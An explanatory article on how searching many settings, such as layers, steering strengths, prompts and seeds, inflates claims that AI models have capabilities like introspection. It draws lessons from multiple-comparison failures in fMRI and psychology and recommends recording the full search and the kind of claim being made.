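# Statistical standards for claims that a model has a capability, when many settings were searched

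## How searching many settings produces false findings

To claim that an AI model has a capability is to claim that it succeeds at some task more often than chance would explain. This is straightforward to test when there is one obvious way to do it, but for many capabilities there isn't. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a language model can report on its own internal state has to decide which part of the network to examine, how strongly to disturb it and how to word the question, with little theory to guide these choices. Researchers usually try many combinations and report the one that worked best. This is a sensible way to explore, but the reported number can't be read as if only one combination had been tested, because a wide enough search will find a combination that looks impressive even in a model that lacks the capability.

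A *setting* is one such combination of choices, for example layer 20, strength 4, prompt A. A *sweep* runs the same measurement at many settings. Geneticists, medical researchers and brain-imaging researchers dealt with false findings from large searches well before language models existed, and much of their statistics applies here.

### What researchers sweep, and why

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network computes a long list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, mostly consists of reading or changing these activations.

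In probing, the reading method described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a researcher runs a model on labelled texts, keeps the activations from one layer, and trains a separate classifier (the probe) to predict the label from those activations alone. The label might be a word's part of speech, or whether a review is favourable. If the probe predicts well on new texts, information about the label is present at that layer. Since nobody knows beforehand where the information is, researchers train probes throughout the network. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) trained one for every pairing of layer and token position, using every fourth layer and nine positions. For a model of 32 layers, that would be roughly 80 probes.

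*Concept injection*, also known as steering, changes a model's activations while it runs. The researcher builds a vector v that stands for a concept, multiplies it by a strength s, and adds it to the activations h at a chosen layer, giving h + s·v. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prompted a model with "Tell me about" followed by each of 50 random words. The vector for each word was the activations just before the reply began, minus the average activations for other words. Lindsey then injected the vector while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A related method averages the activations over many answers that show some behaviour and subtracts the average over answers that don't.

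Strength needs tuning because a weak injection may leave the answer unchanged, while a strong one, as Lindsey found, can reduce the output to garbled text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes steering as highly sensitive to this choice and notes that finding a good strength has traditionally taken an exhaustive grid search. Layers are no easier. The best one often differs between behaviours and between models, so researchers have to repeat the sweep each time, as Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, point out. Their own full sweep covered 22 layers and 5 strengths, or 110 steered runs per behaviour. With five behaviours on three models, that makes 1,650 runs. (They also found a way to search less. A cheap measure of how well the training activations separate picked out three layers per sweep, and trying only those recovered a median of 97% of the best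 achievable gain with 15 runs instead of 110.)

Prompts and concepts are also settings that can be searched. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up to Lindsey's work, covers 500 concepts and seven wordings of the question. For one 62-layer model, the researchers chose layer 37 and strength 4 because that setting gave the highest success rate. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in that model but did not affect a larger one, so whether an effect appears can depend on the wording. Rerunning with a new random seed and keeping the better result is also a search. The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as which words the model samples or where a probe starts its training.

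Trying several analyses on the same data is also a way of searching many settings. In *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024) examined a hospital dataset where five choices, such as whether to drop or fill in missing values and whether to use a mean or a median, combined to give 48 analyses of one medical question.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and false positives

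A *null hypothesis*, or null, is a precise statement of what the data would look like if the claimed effect were absent. It has to be specific enough to calculate with, such as "The model names the right concept on 2% of trials, independently each time, at every setting." A statement like "The injection makes no difference" is too vague.

The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A significant result when the null is true is a *false positive*, and at this threshold about one in twenty tests of true nulls produces one. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null has a 1% chance of being true, though people often read it that way. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence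 intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, from students to people who teach statistical methods.

Calculating a p-value requires assuming a whole model of how the data came about. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this includes an assumption especially important for sweeps, that nobody looked at the results before deciding which analysis to present. A small p-value can mean that the null is false, but it can also mean that someone selected it because it was small.

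The size of the problem is easy to work out. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a whole set of tests. With a threshold of 5%, a single test of a true null avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. If m tests are independent, they all avoid one with probability 0.95ᵐ, which gives

family-wise error rate = 1 − 0.95ᵐ.

If no effect is real, the chance of at least one false positive in independent tests at the 5% significance level is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) gives the last two figures for geneticists.

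In 2008, for example, Mathews, Johnson and Neil reported that women who ate breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to have boys, with p = 0.0034. Young, Bang and Oktay counted 132 food items over two time periods in the data, or 264 tests. *Paper Refutes Notion that Eating a Certain Cereal will Result in More Male Babies* (2009), a press release from the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS), puts the expected number of false positives at about 13. Young, Bang and Oktay also shuffled the babies' sexes at random to remove any real link with diet, then reran the analysis. According to Mandl and colleagues, a p-value as small as 0.0034 turned up about 28% of the time.

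Mathews and colleagues answered in *Reply to Comment by Young et al* that they had no advance hypotheses about individual foods, had interpreted those results cautiously, and had left the cereal finding out of their abstract. That is a fair defence of their wording, but it does not change the 28% figure.

If the 264 tests had been independent, the formula would have given 59% instead of 28%. Part of the gap probably exists because people eat foods in combinations, so tests of different foods partly repeat each other. Tests of neighbouring layers in a neural network are likely to overlap in the same way.

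### An example sweep

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can name concepts that they inject into its activations. They try every combination of 10 layers, 5 strengths and 2 prompts, and test each of these 100 settings on 50 concepts. If the model has no such ability but guesses correctly by luck on 2% of trials, a typical setting scores 1 out of 50.

If the team had fixed one setting in advance, a score of 4 out of 50 would have been some evidence of the capability. Under the null, the probabilities of scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 36.4%, 37.2%, 18.6% and 6.1%, which leaves a probability of about 1.8% for a score of 4 or more (p ≈ 0.018).

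Now suppose that 4 out of 50 is the best score in the whole sweep of 100 settings. If the model lacks the capability and the settings are independent, the probability that all 100 score below 4 is 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 17%. The best setting therefore scores at least 4 about 83% of the time. On average, almost two of the 100 settings do. A score that looked like evidence in one planned test is roughly what we would expect as the best score in the sweep from a model without the capability.

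The 83% figure assumes that the settings are independent, which isn't true of a real sweep. All the settings share one model and one list of concepts, and layer 20 is likely to behave much like layer 21. If all 100 settings always gave identical answers, the team would in effect have run one test, and the figure would drop to 1.8%. For a real sweep, it lies somewhere between 1.8% and 83%.

Some findings are credible even after a large search. In one of the sweeps by Hundia and colleagues, steering toward a preference for immediate rewards raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy at showing the target behaviour from 24% to 98%, measured on 50 examples not used to choose the setting. Luck among 110 settings doesn't produce a jump that large. But in another of their sweeps, for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer raised accuracy only from 86% to 88%, a difference of one answer in 50.

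### The winner's curse

Picking the best result also inflates the measured effect. In the example sweep, where the settings are independent and none has an effect, the true rate is 2% at every setting, but the best score averages about 4.2 out of 50, or 8.3%. Real effects are inflated too, because the top-scoring setting is usually a good one that also had a lucky run. This upward bias from selecting the largest measured effect is called the *winner's curse*.

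*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows how selective reporting can inflate scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models in which people compare two answers and vote for the better one. The researchers entered the same model twice without telling the organisers that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points each way, so noise could easily explain the gap. But a developer who tested both copies privately and published only the higher-scoring one would gain 17 points without improving the model.

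A stricter significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse among the results that pass, because only the larger overestimates pass it. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* shows this with brain-imaging data.

### Three ways to be wrong

A positive finding from a sweep can mislead for three separate reasons, and they need different remedies.

One way a search can produce a false finding is by luck. The model does nothing unusual at any setting, but with so many settings tried, the best result looks impressive by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that when interpretability researchers scan many components of a network and select the best-looking one, the ordinary margins of error around it are too optimistic. The remedy is to correct for the search by estimating how good the best result of an equally large search would look under the null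 hypothesis.

A false finding can also come from a comparison that doesn't rule out a more mundane explanation. The effect is real and will recur when someone repeats the experiment with new concepts, but its cause is less interesting than the claim. For example, an injected vector might make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. The model would then answer "yes" more often to "do you detect an injected thought?", whether or not it detects anything. Lindsey checked for this with unrelated yes-or-no questions. Probing results can have mundane explanations too. Belinkov reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from networks with random weights, and others in which a flexible probe could score well by memorising its training data, so that the score reflected the probe more than the model.

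The remaining error is using a measure that does not capture the capability. Injecting the vector for "bread" at a late layer makes the model more likely to output "bread", which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* treats as unsurprising. Counting how often the word appears would measure this effect, which can occur without the model detecting anything unusual. The researchers therefore scored detecting an injection separately from naming the concept. Similarly, a probe may decode a property from the activations even though that property plays no part in the model's behaviour.

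Correcting for the number of settings searched removes only the false findings that arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a small experiment that produced findings of this kind. The researchers set the weights of BERT, a language model, at random, so that it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested, layer by layer and component by component, whether its activations correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Without correction, some of the correlations were statistically significant. The researchers expect a standard correction to remove them.

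But a simple probe trained on the same random network also predicted the reviewers' opinions better than chance, and correcting for the number of layers would not eliminate that result. Presumably a random network still preserves some information about which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" reveal the opinion. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the trained network with a randomised one. Even if the probe predicts opinions better from the trained network, this shows only that the opinion can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it.

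## What psychology and brain imaging learned from their false findings

Brain imaging is perhaps the kind of research most like a model sweep. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with nerve activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and one scan can cover more than 100,000 of them. Researchers usually run the same test on every voxel and report where the result was significant. Neighbouring voxels also behave alike, as neighbouring layers of a network probably do. Psychologists typically work with far fewer measurements, but they discovered that ordinary choices about how to analyse an experiment can amount to a search too. Both fields have since tried several remedies, and there is now some evidence about which ones help.

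### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal in each voxel while a photograph was showing with the signal during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of voxels in the brain cavity and a smaller region in the spinal column appeared to respond to the photographs. When the researchers corrected for the number of voxels, no voxels remained significant, even at a family-wise error rate of 25% instead of 5%.

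A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so even if none of them responded to anything, about 130 would pass a threshold of 0.001 on average. Many laboratories still thought this threshold was protection enough, because it is fifty times stricter than the conventional 0.05. Many researchers also ignored any cluster smaller than some fixed size, such as ten voxels. The error rate of this combination was unknown, because it depends on how many voxels there are and how closely neighbouring voxels resemble each other. *Can Parametric Statistical Methods Be Trusted for fMRI Based Group Studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015) measured the error rate on scans with no real effect, and most of the standard programs found at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses.

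Proper corrections for multiple comparisons were already available in all the major software. Bennett and colleagues checked 490 fMRI articles from 2008 in five journals and found that 347 (71%) had used one. At a conference poster session, the figure was 9 out of 42.

### Circular analysis

Correcting for multiple tests helps researchers decide whether an effect exists, but it does not make the measured size of a selected effect trustworthy. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) questioned studies that reported correlations of 0.8 or more (1 is a perfect match) between people's brain activity and their personality or emotion scores. Those values seemed too high for such noisy measurements. When people take a personality test twice, their scores rarely correlate above 0.8, and repeated fMRI measurements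 rarely correlate above 0.7. Even if a trait and a brain signal matched perfectly, the measured correlation should then average at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75.

Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 articles had been calculated, and received replies for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had calculated the correlation in each voxel, selected voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. This is *circular analysis*, an especially severe case of the winner's curse.

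Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments on pure noise, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels, to show how misleading it can be to select voxels by their correlation and then report the average correlation of those voxels. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation of roughly 0.7 or higher to pass a threshold of p < 0.01. Dozens of voxels pass by luck in each experiment, and their average correlation is high because the researcher has discarded all the others. A scatterplot of the selected voxels also looks convincing, so it doesn't reveal the error.

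Circular analysis can also create a false difference between groups. In a study by Takahashi and colleagues, jealousy correlated with activity in one brain region at 0.88 in men but at −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen that region because the correlation was high in men, so luck could inflate the men's correlation but not the women's. An AI researcher would make the same mistake by picking the layer where a large model performs best, testing a small model at that layer, and concluding that only the large model has the capability.

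The simplest remedy is to use half of the scans to select voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. Some statisticians thought the criticism went too far. Nichols and Poline (*Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, 2009) objected to the call for authors to retract or restate results, and argued that brain-imaging researchers already knew the underlying points. Even if they did, more than half of the articles in the survey contained the error.

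### When the correction itself fails

Correcting for multiple tests can still leave too many false positives if the correction relies on a wrong assumption. Eklund and colleagues checked this with scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They drew small groups at random and analysed the scans as if the people had followed an invented timetable of tasks. Nobody had, so any significant result was a false positive. They ran 1.92 million such analyses with the three most common fMRI programs, all set to a family-wise error rate of 5%.

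False-positive rates mostly stayed at or below 5% for tests of individual voxels but reached 60% for tests of clusters. A cluster test keeps every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then checks whether any group of adjoining voxels is larger than chance would produce. The programs calculated the cluster sizes expected by chance as if the similarity between voxels faded quickly with distance. It fades slowly in real scans, so noise alone forms larger clusters than the formula predicts. False positives were much more common with a preliminary threshold of 0.01 than with 0.001.

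Eklund and colleagues also tried a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data, as Young, Bang and Oktay did in the cereal study. It assumes nothing about how resemblance fades with distance, and its error rate stayed near 5% except in some analyses of a single group. *Cluster failure* (2016), the published version of the work with 3 million analyses, reached the same overall conclusions.

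That article originally implied that the problem affected all of some 40,000 fMRI studies. Nichols regretted the number. His rough estimate, which appears with NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), was that about 3,500 papers had used the worst preliminary thresholds with a correction and about 13,000 had used no correction at all. Defenders of the standard method replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that cluster tests fail only when the preliminary threshold is too lenient, as the theory behind them predicts. Nichols agreed that a threshold of 0.001 was much better, but noted that the error rate was still almost always above 5%.

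Eklund and colleagues' method is useful for someone running a sweep. They ran the entire analysis, as researchers used it, on data where any finding had to be false.

### Seventy teams, one dataset

Even a valid correction covers only the tests it counts, and researchers make many choices before applying it. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risky gains and losses. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses with its usual methods and reported yes or no for each.

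No two teams chose the same analysis. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. For each of three others, only 6% did, and for the remaining five the share was between 21% and 37%. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. At least four teams found a significant result for every hypothesis, so a researcher willing to try several analyses and report the most favourable could have found support for any of the nine, using only methods that experienced laboratories had chosen in good faith.

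Specialists overestimated how many teams would report a significant result. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, fewer than a third of teams did. In a betting market on the outcomes, researchers from outside the project had predicted 69%, and members of the teams had predicted 60%.

The teams agreed much more before they reduced their results to a yes or no. Each team made a map of the strength of the effect in every voxel of the brain, and for each hypothesis, most of these maps were strongly correlated. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that people who cite the project usually leave this out. Publishing the full maps lets readers see the agreement and the weak results that fell just short of a threshold.

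### Researcher flexibility and forking paths

Researchers running psychology experiments can choose what to measure, when to stop collecting data and which participants to compare. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated what happens when they make these choices after seeing the results. All the simulated data were noise, so 5% of experiments should have been significant. Reporting whichever of two related outcomes worked better, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten people to each group if the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7%. Optionally adjusting for gender raised it to 11.7%, and optionally dropping one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. Combining all four kinds of flexibility raised it to 60.7%.

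Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show this. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental tune called "Kalimba". After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles song were 20.1 years old on average and the others 21.5, with p = 0.040. Since a song can't change anyone's date of birth, the result had to be false. They then disclosed that the full experiment had included a third song and 34 students, that they had checked the results after roughly every ten students, and that they had asked about a dozen other things, from political orientation to the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was not significant.

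Disclosure exposes this kind of search when researchers know they tried several analyses. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a harder case, in which a researcher runs only one analysis but would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different. *Questions about too good to be true* (Gelman, 2014) gives the example of a study that linked women's fertility to the colour of their clothes. The researchers had a general hypothesis from the start and may never have tried a second analysis. But they still had to decide which women to exclude, which colours to count and which comparisons to make, and the data could have influenced each decision.

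This matters because a p-value applies to the whole procedure, including the choice of analysis. Suppose the team in the example sweep looks at a plot of all 100 settings, sees that layer 20 stands out and tests only that. It calculates one p-value and may sincerely believe it ran one test. But if another setting had stood out by chance, the team would have tested that one. If it can reliably spot the best setting by eye, its chance of finding a score of at least 4 out of 50 in a model without the capability is the same 83% as if it had formally tested all 100 (again assuming independent settings).

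### How many findings survived

Replication projects test published findings by repeating the studies with new data. The Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reported replications of 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

A much broader project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education. It found that 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and in the same direction. The repeats had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so most should have succeeded if the original effect sizes were right. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies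 to 0.10 in the repeats. The winner's curse would produce a drop of this kind, since the researchers chose only positive claims to repeat. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, because the new study may differ in some way that matters. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) had at least five researchers independently reanalyse one claim from each of 100 studies, using the original data. The researchers reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, but all of them agreed with it for only 34 of the 100 claims. Claims from experiments were more robust than claims from observational data. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more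 likely to match the original result, so inexperience does not seem to explain the disagreement. The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, either because the original authors had leaned towards larger ones or because the reanalysts leaned towards smaller ones.

### Which remedies worked

Brain-imaging researchers largely adopted the easiest remedy, correcting for multiple tests. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018) reports that uncorrected results had become much rarer than in earlier surveys. But of 270 studies that tested clusters, 142 either used a preliminary threshold more lenient than 0.001 or didn't state their threshold. Users of FSL, one of the three programs that Eklund and colleagues tested, mostly kept its default of 0.01.

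A statistical correction for multiple tests can't account for analyses that nobody reports. *Preregistration* addresses this by having researchers publish a dated record of their hypothesis, procedure and analysis before the data that will test the hypothesis exist. In a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan at that stage and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, which removes much of the reason to search for a positive one.

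Positive results are far less common in registered reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary psychology papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), and found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt or for replications. Because of this kind of self-selection, van den Akker and colleagues, whose work Bastian describes in *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* (2024), caution against crediting preregistration itself with such differences. Still, about half of published claims fail to replicate, so ordinary papers can hardly be right about 96% of their hypotheses.

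Clinical trials show a similar drop in significant results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register the main outcome in advance, only 2 did. The most natural explanation is that researchers could no longer choose whichever outcome had turned out well and present it as the main one. But a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials can't rule out other explanations, such as improvements in ordinary care that left less room for new treatments to help.

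Public trial registers also let anyone look up which trials researchers started and check whether the results ever appeared. Bastian credits this benefit to the registers' near-universal use. People can't learn much about missing studies from a register that only a few volunteers use.

The effect of preregistration depends on how much it specifies. Bastian reports a study in which Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of *p-hacking*, adjusting an analysis until its result becomes significant, in economics experiments. Preregistered experiments showed about as many signs as the rest, but those with a full analysis plan seemed to show fewer.

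Researchers also often depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Clayson and colleagues found 385 preregistrations for studies measuring electrical activity in the brain. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those papers followed the plan in full. Claesen and colleagues, whose results Bastian also summarises, checked the first 27 studies to receive a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only 3 had either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. Many of the changes were trivial, and there can be good reasons to improve a plan. But 14 studies included unplanned analyses, and only 3 of those disclosed this. Five left out planned analyses, and only 2 of those disclosed it.

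The most awkward case was a paper about the benefits of rigorous methods. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023), Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had replicated each other's new findings 86% of the time, and credited practices that included preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. The laboratories had preregistered individual experiments, but not the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper stated otherwise. They had designed the project largely to study a different question, whether effects shrink as researchers keep repeating an experiment. The journal also found that the authors had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The findings may well have replicated as often as the paper reported, but its central comparison was as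 flexible as any other unregistered analysis. Readers could discover this only by comparing the paper with its registration line by line.

### What carries over to AI models

Research on AI models has some advantages over psychology and brain imaging. Eklund and colleagues had to wait for other scientists to share hundreds of brain scans, but a randomised network like the BERT model described earlier is easy to build, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. Another team can also download the same model and replicate an experiment in hours.

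But we may learn very little from repeating an experiment on a model exactly. A psychologist who repeats an experiment recruits new people, so luck in the first sample doesn't carry over. If there is no randomness in how a model picks words, the same inputs produce the same answers, including any that were right by luck. A useful replication therefore needs new concepts, prompts or models.

The salmon analogy also has a limit. An ordinary correction removed the fish's apparent brain activity, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of neural networks have a deeper problem, because several incompatible accounts of how a network produces a behaviour can fit the same measurements equally well.

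Because experiments on models take little effort to run, it is also easier to search many settings without anyone noticing. Psychologists have to recruit participants and usually need approval from an ethics committee, so an abandoned experiment tends to leave some trace. Someone who tries 1,000 settings on a downloaded model can delete 999 of the results, and can even finish the sweep before preregistering the winning setting as a prediction. Outsiders can rarely detect this, so they depend on researchers to record everything they tried.

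## Stating the claim and recording everything that was searched

A team could use the 100 scores from the example sweep to support different claims. "The model can name injected concepts" requires only that the model succeed in at least one setting, while "the model does this best at layer 20" compares layer 20 with every other layer. These claims need different tests, so the first step is to write down which one the team is making.

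### Four kinds of claim

Most claims from a sweep take one of four forms.

| Claim | What would count against it | Tests to correct together |
|---|---|---|
| The capability appears at some setting | The best score is no higher than the best of an equally large sweep with no effect | Every setting tried |
| It appears at a stated rate | New concepts give a clearly different rate | Only one test if the team fixed the setting beforehand, otherwise every setting it chose from |
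| It is located at a particular layer | Another layer does just as well, or the best layer changes with new concepts | Every comparison between layers that could have supported the claim |
| It is greater in one model than in another | The gap disappears when both models get the same search | Every pair of models, at every setting where the team compared them |

A claim that the capability appears *at some setting* is hard to refute, because someone can always suggest another prompt. It becomes testable once the team names the range of settings it searched and the smallest success rate it cares about. For example, a team might claim that the model names at least 20% of concepts at one or more of the 100 settings. A setting with a true rate of 20% would score 4 or fewer out of 50 only about 2% of the time. If the best score in the sweep is 4, the claim is probably false, although the model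 could still succeed at a lower rate.

A team that reports a rate must also state which population the rate covers. "20% of concepts" could mean 20% of the 50 words tested or 20% of common English nouns, and the second claim requires a test list that represents common nouns. If the team picked the setting for its high score, the winner's curse inflates the rate, so the team should measure it again on new concepts.

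Claims about location often go wrong because researchers test each layer separately. Suppose layer 20 scores 4 out of 50 (p ≈ 0.018) and layer 21 scores 3 (p ≈ 0.078). Only layer 20 is significant, but the two layers differ by a single answer, so the team has to test the difference between them. With 10 layers, that means 9 comparisons if the team named layer 20 in advance, or 45 if it would have reported any other layer or pair of layers just as readily. One strength may also suit some layers better than others, so for a fair comparison the team has to choose each layer's strength from the same set.

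Even if one layer clearly scores best, that doesn't show that the model does the relevant computation there, since later layers may do it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and then, for each main assumption, give a test of it, explain how the conclusion would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They found no section on such assumptions in 10 papers. They report the same for 30 papers judged from abstracts, but that adds little evidence, because an abstract would rarely mention such a section.

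Comparisons between models need equal searches. Suppose neither of two models has the capability, and a team tries 100 independent settings on the larger one but only 10 on the smaller. The best score will average about 4.2 out of 50 for the larger model and 2.7 for the smaller, so the larger model will appear to have an advantage.

### Keeping a record of the search

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends that researchers specify the model, layers, behaviour and criteria for success before applying a method, then vary details such as random seeds and report more than the favourable measures. They can report the other measures only if they know everything they tried.

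The easiest way to record every run is to have the code do it. For each run, including those that crashed or that someone stopped early, the code adds a line to a file that nobody edits. The line lists the date, model version, layer, strength, prompt, concept list, seed, grading method and score. People also make decisions that the code can't record, so the team needs to write a dated note whenever, for example, someone reads 20 outputs and drops a prompt.

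Some of the choices that matter most rarely reach the published paper:

- **Concept lists.** A team may replace abstract words like "justice" with concrete ones like "bread" because the model did badly on the abstract ones. The final list then favours success.
- **Prompt wordings.** Papers usually give the final wording of the question but not the ones that failed.
- **Grading prompts.** Researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers, and its instructions decide whether "loaf" counts as naming "bread".
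- **Rules for discarding incoherent outputs.** If the model gets 4 of 50 concepts right and the team throws out 30 garbled answers, the success rate rises from 8% to 20%.
- **Abandoned pilots and other models.** These belong in the record even if the team thinks of them as practice.

Suppose a paper reports a sweep of 6 layers, 5 strengths and 2 prompts, or 60 settings. The team's record might look like this:

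| What the team did | Results added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reported sweep | 60 | 60 |
| Tried three other prompts at all 30 combinations of layer and strength, then dropped them | 90 | 150 |
| Ran both final prompts with an earlier concept list | 60 | 210 |
| Ran a pilot on another model at 30 settings | 30 | 240 |
| Regraded the reported sweep with a second grading prompt | 60 | 300 |
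| Recalculated the scores under both grading prompts without the garbled outputs | 120 | 420 |

The reported sweep was one-seventh of the search. Suppose the best score was 6 out of 50. If chance success is 2% and the settings are independent, the best of 60 settings reaches 6 only about 3% of the time, so the result looks significant. But the best of the 240 settings that produced separate outputs reaches 6 about 11% of the time. Regrading raises that chance further, though by less than 180 new runs would, because it reuses the same answers.

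The pilot belongs in the total if the team would have written the paper about that model had it worked, but not if they only used it to check that the code ran. In the first case, it was another chance to find something. Asking what the team would have done also settles most doubtful cases, including the unplanned choices that Gelman and Loken described in psychology. People tend to answer in their own favor after seeing the results, so it is better to write the answer down before each run.

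### The choice of metric, and the dispute over emergent abilities

The way a team scores the answers is also part of the search, and it can affect whether a model appears to have a capability. The best-known example is a dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In its graphs, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. OpenAI's early GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. If abilities appear this way, tests on small models give little warning of what larger ones can do, including anything dangerous.

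Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, then

accuracy = pᴸ.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on 5-token answers | Accuracy on 10-token answers |
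|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

Accuracy per token rises in even steps, but accuracy on ten-token answers barely moves at first and then rises sharply. A small test set exaggerates this pattern. The model in the top row gets about one ten-token answer in 1,000 right, so on 100 questions it will probably score zero and look incapable.

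There is good reason to expect p itself to rise smoothly, because a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text, tends to fall along a regular curve as the number of parameters N grows. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo illustrate this with a loss per token of (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and raising it to the power L gives a curve much like the published ones. This is only an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, real errors are not independent.

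"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong tokens, and performance then improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities people had labelled emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. One is exact match, and the other gives 1 if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. In the paper's image-processing experiments, choosing a suitable scoring cutoff also made networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

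"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises the problem of multiple testing. It puts the number of combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench at about a million, although its own figures (220 tasks × 40 metrics × 10 model families) give 88,000. With either number, some of the curves could show a jump by chance.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In their original article, they warned that exact match could disguise gradual progress, and showed the loss improving on six tasks while small models' scores stayed flat. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argued that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 isn't much use. He also pointed out that nobody had shown that the smooth metrics could predict when the exact-match score would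 jump, and that even the loss bent sharply on some tasks.

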